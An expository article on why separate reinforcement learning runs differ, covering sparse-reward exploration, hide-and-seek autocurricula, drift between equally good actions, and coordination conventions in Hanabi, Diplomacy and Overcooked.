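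DreamerV3 learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. It improves its policy on imagined sequences that start from stored experience, so it can learn from a rare success many times. No run of PPO, Rainbow or IMPALA found a diamond in the same number of steps. Rainbow also reuses stored experience, so reuse alone was not enough to find one.

The researchers also made the task easier by letting blocks break faster. Breaking a block normally requires the same action many times in a row, which an agent that samples its actions is unlikely to produce. A later agent, Dreamer 4, avoids much of the search for a first success by learning from recordings of human play before it practises in its world model (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

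### Similar training, different results

An agent can also find a reward many times in training and still fail to reach it reliably afterwards. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, the May 2026 study from the previous section, trained agents to move between any two squares of an eight-by-eight grid. Each agent had 16 steps per episode and earned a reward only at the goal. Across 20 seeds, success rates ranged from 27% to 46% during training, and the range widened to 26% to 67% in the final test, where agents no longer took random actions.

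Training success only partly predicted the test result, with a correlation of about 0.5. The seed with the highest training success, 46%, scored 53% in the test. Another seed reached 41% in training but scored 26% in the test, tied for the worst result.

In the test, an agent always made the same move from a given square towards a given goal, so any path that missed the goal eventually ended in a trap, either a wrong square where the agent stopped or a loop it repeated. The study examined these paths for every seed and goal in five versions of the experiment. In 54% of cases, a single trap caught the agent from at least half of the starting squares, and from more squares than led to the goal. In those cases, the agents reached the goal from only about 7% of starting squares. During training, an occasional random move could free an agent from a trap, which may be one reason the training and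 test success rates differed.

The results don't show whether longer training would have removed these traps. Each agent trained for only 500 episodes, while the grid has 4,032 combinations of start and goal. Most combinations therefore never came up in a given run, and agents with different seeds practised different ones.

### What makes every run succeed?

An exploration method that suits the task can succeed in almost every run where other methods almost always fail. In one of Carlson's mazes, narrow spiral corridors connect eight chambers. Go-Explore and the basic version of TopoExplore didn't enter all eight in any of 30 seeds, but a version of TopoExplore with a bonus for doorways and other bottlenecks did so in 28. In an open field with no walls to follow, however, the basic version did better than the doorway-bonus version.

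Across 189 test worlds, Go-Explore found the goal in 152 and PPO with the RND bonus found it in four. The comparison is uneven because archive methods like Go-Explore could restore a saved situation exactly, which is impossible in many real tasks. When it is possible, the gain can be very large, as in *First return, then explore* (2020), where Go-Explore substantially beat the human world record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge.

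If the chance p of finding a reward in each episode stays constant, larger batches don't change the chance of finding it in a fixed number of episodes. They can help when the policy becomes less random with each update, because the agent gets more attempts before its exploration narrows. Burda and colleagues found that agents with more parallel copies of the game, and therefore larger batches, had higher returns after a similar number of updates. But these agents also saw up to 16 billion frames, compared with 0.5 billion, so the extra experience may explain part of the benefit. Batch size also matters in the hide-and-seek experiments in the next section.

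Training longer is the simplest remedy if the chance of success stays constant or rises. If it falls quickly, new runs may be a better use of the same computing time. In the earlier example where p halves every 500,000 episodes, a run that has failed for two million episodes has only about a 4% chance of ever succeeding, while a new run has a 51% chance.

### Is a failing run late or stuck?

A flat learning curve can come from a late run, which still has a realistic chance of finding the reward, or from a stuck run, which has almost none. Patterson and colleagues show an agent that reached the goal of a maze by chance in its first 200 steps. Its next episode was so long that its return stayed near zero for some time, but it later learned a nearly optimal route. Someone who stopped the run during that time might have called it stuck.

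The times at which other runs succeed give some evidence of whether a failed run just needed more training. If all runs have the same constant chance of success, the share still failing follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale against training time. If the line flattens, exploration may be fading, or some seeds may have had a much lower chance from the start. If many runs are still succeeding near the end of the experiment, as in Carlson's, it is more likely that the rest just needed more time.

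Researchers can examine a run that hasn't found the reward by copying it and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If some copies succeed, the original probably needed more time. If none do, the result is harder to interpret, because after n failed attempts the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Even 300,000 failed episodes would not rule out a one-in-a-million chance per episode.

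The cause of a flat curve can help show whether a run is stuck or only late. A numerical problem like the one in Bjorck and colleagues' walking robots suggests that the run is stuck. To test for ray interference, in which competing skills cause a plateau, Schaul and colleagues suggest changing the network or training on more data from other policies. If the plateau then disappears, ray interference probably caused it, and the original run may only have been late.

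Limits on episode length can hide how badly an agent is doing. They return the agent to the start if it takes too long, which can also free it if it is trapped. Patterson and colleagues found that a short limit on Mountain Car made an algorithm's average look better and its runs look more alike. With a limit of 200 steps, an agent that needs 300 steps to climb the hill gets the same score as one that would never reach the top.

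## Do competing agents discover strategies in the same order every time?

In the tasks covered so far, the reward stayed in one place, but when agents compete, a new strategy on one side changes what earns a reward on the other. In an OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek went through six stages of strategy, each a response to the one before. A strategy that is useful only against another strategy should appear after it in nearly every run. But runs can still differ in how long they take, how many stages they reach, and which response the agents find when several would work.

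### How an autocurriculum works

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of training tasks that get harder as the agent improves. A person usually designs it, but in an autocurriculum, learning agents create new tasks for one another. The hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), takes the term from earlier work by Joel Leibo and colleagues.

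Researchers usually produce an autocurriculum with self-play, in which an agent plays copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves as the agent does, so the games stay challenging. This can fail if one side gets too far ahead. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simulated robots to race past each other. When each robot always faced its opponent's latest version, one became much better early on and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

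### The rules of hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues built their game in a physics simulator. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects, and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see only what is in their line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of them.

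An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns a reward. After that, the hiders earn 1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Agents also get a penalty for going too far outside the play area, but they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

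All the agents shared one policy network, trained with PPO, but each acted on its own observations. When the researchers gave each agent its own network, the agents still went through all six stages, but needed more games. The experiment did not use population-based training (covered in a later section), which other researchers had used for the game Capture the Flag.

### Six stages of strategy

| Strategy | Side | Episodes of training before it appeared |
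|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to enter forts | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking ramps away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Surfing on boxes | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes | Hiders | Later, no count given |

The hiders build a fort by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers then learn to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. In response, the hiders use the preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

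Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end here, but the seekers found a way to use the locked ramps. They bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. This works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they are off the ground, and a box moves with the agent holding it. The hiders respond by locking every box they are not using before they build their fort.

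Reward alone would not reveal these stages. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. To follow the strategies, the researchers also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked.

### Why a counter-strategy comes second

A policy gradient makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns against the current opponents. A response to a strategy that no opponent uses yet does not increase returns, and it may waste time.

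Suppose that a seeker shut out of a fort sees no hiders for all 144 scored steps and gets −144. If it fetches a ramp and gets in with 60 steps left, it gets −24, a gain of 120. If there is no fort, fetching the ramp delays it by 20 steps, and it loses 40. (These numbers are invented, apart from the game's rewards and episode length.) If the hiders build a fort in a fraction x of games, the average benefit of fetching a ramp is

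$$120x - 40(1-x) = 160x - 40$$

Fetching a ramp hurts seekers on average until the hiders build forts in at least 25% of games, so until then training makes seekers less likely to do it. A more careful seeker might avoid wasted trips by checking for a fort first, but it would still gain nothing if the hiders never built one.

The same reasoning applies to the later stages. Hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers use them. Surfing on a box is harder than carrying a ramp to the fort, so seekers gain little from it while the ramps are unlocked. Locking the spare boxes doesn't help the hiders until seekers surf. Six stages can be arranged in 720 orders, and only one puts every response after the strategy it responds to.

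There could still be exceptions. A seeker might use a ramp to get over an ordinary wall before any hider has built a fort. Hiders might also learn to lock everything they can reach, and so defend against box surfing before any seeker has tried it. That run would skip the last two stages. The argument implies that a counter probably appears after the strategy it defeats if both appear, but not that either has to appear.

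### Why the timing can vary

The time between stages depends on how hard the next response is to find. The hiders needed only about 10 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps away, perhaps because they could already drag and lock boxes. The seekers needed about 270 million more to discover box surfing, which takes a long series of actions and is rewarded only at the end. This resembles the sparse rewards in the previous section, except that the other side's behaviour determines when the reward becomes available.

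A delay at one stage also postpones the stages that depend on it. Suppose the four successive waits before box surfing starts average 25, 75, 10 and 270 million episodes, and each varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of a fifth of its average. The standard deviation would then be 5 million episodes for the start of fort building and about 56 million for the start of box surfing. Two runs with the same training setup could easily be at different stages after the same amount of training.

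Another game in the same paper gives some evidence that timing can change a lot while the strategy stays much the same. The hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation time, when the seekers couldn't move, and trap them there with boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. The strategy took 35 billion steps of experience to emerge when hiders had no penalty for being near the outer walls, about 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation time, and 140 billion when it applied throughout the game. These differences came from changes to the rules, and possibly some luck, so they don't show how much timing varies from seed to seed.

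### What three runs can show

The main hide-and-seek plots cover three runs with different seeds, and Baker and colleagues describe one order of stages for all of them. They give one approximate episode count for each of the four stages from fort building to box surfing, but do not report in numbers how much the runs differed. Elsewhere they report that the default setup took 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, about 20% more than the 110 million in their main account. The difference could come from different runs or from a different way of deciding when a stage has begun.

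Three runs with the same order are enough to rule out a purely random one. If all 720 orders were equally likely, three runs would agree only about once in 518,000 experiments. But three runs can easily miss a less common order. Even if 63% of runs departed from the usual order, all three would follow it about 5% of the time. The case for a fixed order therefore rests more on the incentives in the game than on the number of runs.

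### Runs that stop early or take another route

Batch size affected whether the agents reached ramp defence at all. By default, each update used a batch of 64,000 chunks of play, each ten steps long. Halving the batch size hardly changed the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached it. A small batch contains fewer examples of a rare success, so random variation in returns may make a promising new strategy hard to detect.

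Restricting the information used in training had a similar effect. A second network estimates each agent's future return, and by default it receives the full state of the game, including what the agent cannot see. When the researchers hid that extra information from the network, the agents did not get past ramp use with the same computing budget.

These failures are consistent with a fixed order, because a run can stop partway through a sequence without changing the order. But they suggest that a run is not guaranteed to reach the later stages. At a batch size between 16,000 and 32,000, some seeds might reach those stages and others might not, but the paper does not test this.

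Baker and colleagues also made the environment less random in several ways, with the batch size unchanged:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | Six stages |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | Six stages |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | Six stages |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | Random | Four stages |
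| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | Random | Two stages, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Random | Two stages, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Fixed | Two stages |

The researchers conclude that randomness helps new strategies emerge, but the agents went through all six stages in every version with walls, even when the teams and boxes were fixed. Walls may also matter because they can form part of a fort. A single hider in an open space has only 96 steps to surround itself with boxes, so carrying one box as a shield may be easier.

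If hiders use shields instead of forts, seekers have nothing to climb into, and the later stages serve no purpose. A different response early in training can therefore change which strategies agents discover later. The environment seems to have caused the change in these experiments. A seed could have the same effect if two responses were about equally easy to find, but the paper gives only one result for each version, so it can't show whether this happens.

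Sometimes agents learn a different response at the same point in the sequence. In a simpler version of the game with one fixed room, the agents could not lock ramps. The hiders still learned to defend against ramps, but they did so by dragging the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

### Sumo wrestlers and strategies that cycle

Agents are less likely to discover strategies in a fixed order when the strategies don't depend on each other. Bansal and colleagues report that different seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour in their simulated sumo matches, where an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. In one run, humanoid wrestlers learned a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another, one wrestler learned to charge, while the other tried to trick it by stepping aside at the edge of the ring.

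An agent can learn either head-butting or charging without the other, so chance can influence which it finds first and whether it finds both. But stepping aside is most useful against an opponent that charges, so it would probably come after charging in any run that had both. The paper describes these two runs but does not report how many seeds produced each strategy.

Agents also have to learn some skills first because others depend on them. For example, a humanoid must be able to stand before it can charge an opponent. To make sure agents learned such basics, Bansal and colleagues rewarded them at every step for things like staying upright, then phased this reward out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. A later section covers whether the chess program AlphaZero learns chess ideas in a consistent order.

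Strategies can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If most opponents play rock, an agent learns paper, which makes scissors worthwhile, and then rock again. Each strategy follows the one it beats, so the cycle goes in the same direction in every run. But the cycle has no final stage, so an agent's final strategy depends on where it started and when training stopped.

The sumo agents may have cycled through strategies. After very long training, they became too specialized against their particular opponents, and their win rates rose and fell as both sides adapted. But win rates alone cannot show whether the agents returned to old strategies or kept finding new ones.

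Training against older opponents should make cycling less likely, because an agent that abandons a good response will still meet the strategy that response worked against. Bansal and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents. Humanoids that trained against opponent versions from the more recent half of training won 63% of their matches against agents from the other three groups, while those that trained only against the latest version won 25%. For four-legged robots, sampling opponents from all of training worked best, with 50% wins compared with 34% for the latest version only.

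Hide-and-seek may be less prone to cycles than wrestling because hiders can combine defences. They can lock the ramps, lock the spare boxes and build a fort in the same game, while a wrestler cannot charge and step aside at the same time.

### Traders that find different roles

Agents can create new opportunities for each other without competing directly. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 16 agents, each with its own network, to collect and eat fruit. Half of them, the apple farmers, could harvest apples easily but got a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for an apple. For the banana farmers, the reverse was true. The agents could offer to exchange fruit, but had to discover that trading was worthwhile.

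The agents first produced fruit to eat, then produced fruit to sell, and finally, in some versions, bought fruit to sell elsewhere at a better price. Here too, the later strategies depend on the earlier ones. An agent can sell only if another has fruit to offer in return, and it can profit from reselling only if prices differ between places, which can't happen until other agents trade.

Not every agent reached the last stage. In one version, thin walls separated a region rich in apples, a region rich in bananas, and a middle region with few trees. Agents could trade across the walls but not walk through them. Of the eight agents in the middle, four became merchants, a fifth began acting as one late in training, and three sold only what they had produced. The four established merchants earned more than the other agents of the same type, by 22% among apple farmers and 32% among banana farmers.

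This variation is between agents in one population rather than between seeds. The agents had separate networks and experience, so in some ways they resemble separate runs, but they traded in the same markets and could affect each other's opportunities. Six of the eight agents became merchants when the middle region had even fewer trees, and none did when it had at least half the normal number.

Chance also seems to have affected prices. The rules treated apples and bananas alike, and the two outer regions mirrored each other. Yet agents in the apple-rich region mostly exchanged three apples for one banana, while those in the banana-rich region exchanged three bananas for two apples. Johanson and colleagues see no inherent reason for the two prices to match, since the two groups learned separately through a random process. A new run could just as easily produce the opposite pattern.

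The sequence of offers also differed between two populations. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the most frequent exchange went from one apple for one banana to two for two, then three apples for two bananas, and finally three for three. In the other population, where apple trees were twice as common, the agents quickly settled on three apples for two bananas. Because each condition had only one population, the difference in sequence could be due to the extra trees or to chance. The extra trees probably did make apples worth fewer bananas, because the same pattern appeared across a wider set of separately trained populations.

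Agents may never reach a useful later stage if they lack a habit that leads to it. In the standard game, agents lose reward if they go too long without eating, which encourages them to carry spare fruit. When the researchers removed this penalty, almost no trade developed, even though trading would have earned the agents more. The agents mostly collected the fruit they preferred and ate it quickly, so they had little to trade. When each type of farmer could harvest only its own speciality, trade emerged without the penalty, but later than in the standard game.

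### Do pretrained agents follow the same order?

The hide-and-seek agents started with random weights and had to discover by trial and error what boxes and ramps could do. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried a similar game with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that already had general knowledge of objects and tools. One agent hid and the other sought. Both agents saw the game through generated first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed the games and added lessons to written notes for the next round.

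The hider built a shelter by round 4, and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, so the two strategies took at most 20 and 50 games. In the 2019 experiment, the same strategies took about 25 million and 100 million episodes. Chi and colleagues caution that these numbers do not give a direct ratio of learning efficiency, because their agents began with so much knowledge. The two experiments also differed in their rules and in how agents observed and acted.

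The two strategies appeared in the same order in both experiments, as the argument from incentives predicts, but this is weak evidence for a fixed order. *AgentGarten* describes one recorded run, and two strategies would appear in the expected order half the time by chance. The model's training data may also have included a description of the 2019 experiment, in which case the model could have used the known strategies instead of finding them through competition. The paper does not report ramp defence or box surfing, so it is unclear whether the later stages would have followed.

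Pretrained agents might also be able to discover strategies in a different order. A reinforcement learning agent has no reason to lock away a ramp until seekers have used one against it, but a pretrained agent that already understands what a ramp is for could lock it away in the first game.

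## What decides between equally good strategies?

In hide-and-seek, the rewards favoured each new response to the other team. When two strategies earn the same reward, rewards don't favour either one, yet agents often end up using only one. Random drift can be enough to cause this in a single agent. When agents have to coordinate, each one also learns to fit what the other already does, so a small chance preference can grow into a fixed convention.

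### Drift between two equal actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions that each give a reward of 1. Its softmax policy gives each action a score, called a logit, and makes actions with higher logits more probable. If g is the first logit minus the second, the agent chooses the first action with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). It updates its policy after every choice, using the basic policy gradient from the first section with step size a.

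Because every choice earns 1, every update makes the chosen action more probable:

$$\Delta g = \begin{cases} +2a(1-q) & \text{with probability } q \\ -2aq & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

The agent chooses the more probable action more often, but each of those choices moves g less. The two effects cancel exactly, so the average change is zero. The variance is not:

$$q\,[2a(1-q)]^2 + (1-q)\,[2aq]^2 = 4a^2q(1-q)$$

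The policy therefore drifts at random. It moves fastest when q is 50% and slowest near 0% or 100%, so it spends most of its time near one extreme. With a step size of 0.2, one action reaches a probability of 95% after an average of just over 300 choices. An early lead helps only moderately. If an agent already chooses the first action 73% of the time, that probability has about a 67% chance of reaching 95% before it falls to 5%. Even an extreme preference will eventually reverse, though this can take a very long time.

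*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) shows that a close relative of this algorithm follows nearly the same equation as genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage spreads through a population by chance. The paper's equation also has a selection term, proportional to the difference between the two rewards, that is zero when they are equal.

Most practical algorithms subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average return, from the return before each update. A baseline b multiplies every change in g by 1 − b. An exact baseline of 1 makes every update zero, so the policy stays where it started. With a baseline of 0.9, the steps are a tenth as large and the drift takes about 100 times as long. Real agents have to learn their baseline, so it is often wrong early in training. If the rewards are noisy, even a perfect baseline leaves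 some drift.

A baseline that is too low can even make an agent settle on a worse action. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained agents to choose between actions that paid 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1, so even the action that paid 0 seemed better than expected. The share of 100 runs that settled on that action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

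### How failures strengthen a lead

The exact cancellation depends on every action succeeding. Suppose the agent also has a third action that pays 0. If it chooses the two good actions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the average change in the gap between their logits is

$$a\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)\,(1-\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

This is positive whenever the first action is ahead and some attempts still fail. The updates favor both good actions over the failing one, but the more common good action gets more of the updates. A baseline doesn't change this, because it leaves the average update the same. If an agent starts with probabilities of 40% and 20% for two equally rewarded actions and 40% for the failing one, the average updates bring the good actions to about 88% and 11% by the time failures have fallen to 1%, which widens the first action's lead from two to one to nearly eight to one.

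*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same effect for GRPO, a method for training language models that uses the average reward of a group of attempts as its baseline. In a small test problem with three correct answers, the policy started with equal probabilities, but training still concentrated it on an arbitrary one. Something similar may have happened in chess, where separate AlphaZero runs came to prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez opening.

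### When two agents have to match

Now suppose two agents each choose option 1 or option 2, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Agent A chooses option 1 with probability p, and agent B with probability q. The average change in A's logit gap is

$$2a\,p(1-p)\,(2q-1)$$

and B's is the same with p and q swapped. If B chooses option 1 more than half the time, training pushes A towards option 1, which in turn pushes B further the same way. This is a consistent push, so no baseline can remove it. With a step size of 0.2, a small shared lead doubles about every 14 rounds. If the agents lean in opposite directions, they first move back towards the middle, where chance decides which option gets the lead.

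If pairs of agents train together and are rewarded for choosing the same one of two equally good options, about half of the pairs will settle on each option. Every pair then scores close to 1, but if we swap partners between two pairs, the new partners match either nearly always or nearly never, for an average score of about 0.5. With ten options, the average would be 0.1. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from separate runs would crash half the time.

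Agents can also get stuck with a worse convention. If matching on option 1 pays 1 and matching on option 2 pays 2, training still pushes an agent towards option 1 whenever its partner chooses it more than two thirds of the time. *ConventionPlay* (2026) also allows for conventions of very different quality.

### Cross-play in Hanabi

In a test called cross-play, researchers train several teams separately, then swap partners between them. They compare the mixed teams' scores with each team's score when its own members play together (self-play). A large gap suggests that the teams have learned incompatible ways of playing.

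Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and the team has to play cards of each colour in order. A player can use a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, so it helps if players agree that a hint also has an extra meaning, such as "play your newest card".

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 two-player teams with a leading method of the time. The teams averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one cross-play mismatch, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". The 12 runs differed in network design as well as seed, so the seed may not explain the whole gap. But Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High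 Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, also found large gaps when PPO runs differed only in their seeds. Two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, while four-player teams scored 24.59 and 0.31.

Comparing seeds may also be a reasonable substitute for comparing training programs that differ more widely. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game, using 11 versions of a program with different settings and network designs. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between versions. They tested only one training method on one game, and they excluded another 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play. Cross-play scores also tended to cluster in several groups, as we would expect if some pairs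 of runs share conventions and others don't.

### Can cross-play fail for other reasons?

Agents can score poorly in cross-play even when their conventions don't clash, because an agent may not have learned how to act in situations that its own partner never created. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The researchers trained ten PPO agents in the usual way, and ten more that began their episodes in situations taken from games between different agents but still practised only with themselves.

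| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The varied starts removed most of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the failures in Overcooked, and that the original game is a poor test of coordination. The shared starting situations may also have led the agents to similar routines, although agents from different runs never trained together.

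In Hanabi, researchers can measure conventions more directly. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) calculates how often a played card should fail if the player knows only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Experienced human players failed 26 percentage points less often than this. The gap was only 1.6 points for agents trained to take hints literally, but 22 points for a more advanced version that could read more into its partner's actions. Part of the difference could come from partners who simply choose to hint at playable cards.

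Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the advanced agents from making plays that relied on particular conventions. Blocking one convention lowered the score only slightly, because some of the plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several at once lowered it by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77. The agents seem to have had several overlapping ways to convey the same information.

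### Conventions in Diplomacy

Conventions also matter in some competitive games. In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe and need temporary allies to make progress. One player can support another's attack, but the support works only if it matches the attacking order. In the version that researchers use most, players cannot talk, so they have to guess what their allies will do.

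*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where alliances are impossible, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after adjusting for luck. In the seven-player game, an equal share of the score is 14.3%. One DORA agent playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent that learned from human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing with six DORA agents scored 1.1%.

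DORA agents also did badly among copies trained with a different seed. An agent from one run scored 7.5% against six from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that separate runs learn different, incompatible ways of playing. Two runs are too few to tell how many such ways exist. As in Overcooked, some of the losses may also come from unfamiliar positions. Still, an agent that began with human data and then trained by self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORA agents, so its success depended heavily on which agents it played against.

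Human data can steer an agent towards conventions that people use. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent whose self-play training keeps it close to human play, and reports that it performs well with humans.

### How Other-Play avoids arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a method that needs no human data. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi is one example. During training, Other-Play gives each player its own random relabelling of the colours in every game. A convention such as "a blue hint means discard" then fails, because one player's blue may be the other's red, but a convention that treats all colours alike still works.

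Hu and colleagues illustrate the choice between equally good strategies with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs match about once in nine games and average a reward of 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the nine identical levers so agents can't use them to coordinate, and agents in every run learn to pull the tenth.

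In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable, the cross-play score was 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Self-play scores stayed near 24 throughout. Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but 15 of the 20 players scored higher with the Other-Play agent, and two scored the same with both.

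Relabelling cannot remove every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so it still works when the colours are shuffled, but a partner from another run has no way to know it.

Treutlein and colleagues found a simple case in which Other-Play itself has two incompatible best solutions. Two agents choose between two levers twice, earning 1 for each match and losing 1 for each mismatch. They can match only by luck in the first round, but if they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each rule gives an average total of 0.5, but an agent that repeats averages −0.5 when paired with one that switches. The researchers fixed this by having each side train up to 32 policies and select one with a ranking function agreed in advance. They consider this unsatisfactory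 because the ranking is itself an arbitrary convention.

Other-Play also requires someone to specify the symmetries. The method in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns relabellings of actions and observations that preserve the average return. These improved coordination more than the game's exact symmetries did, but the method considers only one-to-one relabellings.

### Can more randomness make runs agree?

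Forkel and colleagues found a simpler remedy that doesn't require knowing the symmetries. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a term that favours more random policies. In the matching model, this bonus moves both agents towards 50%. If its weight is above 0.5, it outweighs the incentive to match, and no convention forms. The agents then match only half the time, so the remedy is useful only if the game offers a good way to play without an arbitrary choice.

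Hanabi seems to offer one. When Forkel and colleagues raised the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 and had the trained agents always take their most probable action, two-player cross-play rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play barely changed. With four players, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. Scores this high probably still depend on conventions that every run discovers. In three-player cross-play, Forkel and colleagues' agents scored 24.28. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports 20.41 for agents trained to take hints literally.

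The researchers also proved that, in an idealized setting with exact updates, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, though that policy may be a bad one. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn. In another game, one player sees a cat or a dog and has to help a partner guess which. The player can switch a light on or off without penalty, reveal the animal for a penalty, or end the game for a small guaranteed reward. When the penalty was 3, a large bonus led agents to reveal the animal, which works with any partner. When it was 8, revealing was still the best choice that needed no convention, but the agents took the guaranteed reward because they could not rely on partners trained to act so randomly to guess correctly.

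If all the options are equivalent, agents need some other information to coordinate. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), two agents must pick the same card without communicating, and Other-Play gives them no basis for choosing. The paper's method lets each agent see where the other is attending, so they can settle on a card during the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) instead has the designers agree beforehand. In each run, a language model writes the players' policies as short programs, and a critic approves them only if each player's program satisfies a written specification that all the runs share.

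## Do separately trained chess and Go engines come to play alike?

Separate runs of a chess engine seem to learn the same basics, such as what the pieces are worth, but they can settle on different moves when several are about equally good. In the clearest case, two of four AlphaZero runs came to prefer one reply to a common opening, and the other two preferred another. In Go, separate projects came to favour the same unusual corner move. But those projects shared much of their design, and some later shared data, so their agreement is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems.

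### How AlphaZero-style training works

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns by playing against itself. Given a position, a neural network outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the result of the game. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations, then returns new move probabilities based on how often it tried each move. AlphaZero picks its moves from these. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's probabilities and the result of the game, and the improved network guides the search in the next games. The quantity that training reduces is

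$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the game's result (−1, 0 or 1) and v is the network's prediction of it. The search gives move a the probability πₐ, and the network gives it pₐ. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The seed affects the initial weights, the noise that AlphaZero adds to the network's probabilities to encourage exploration, and the moves it samples early in each game.

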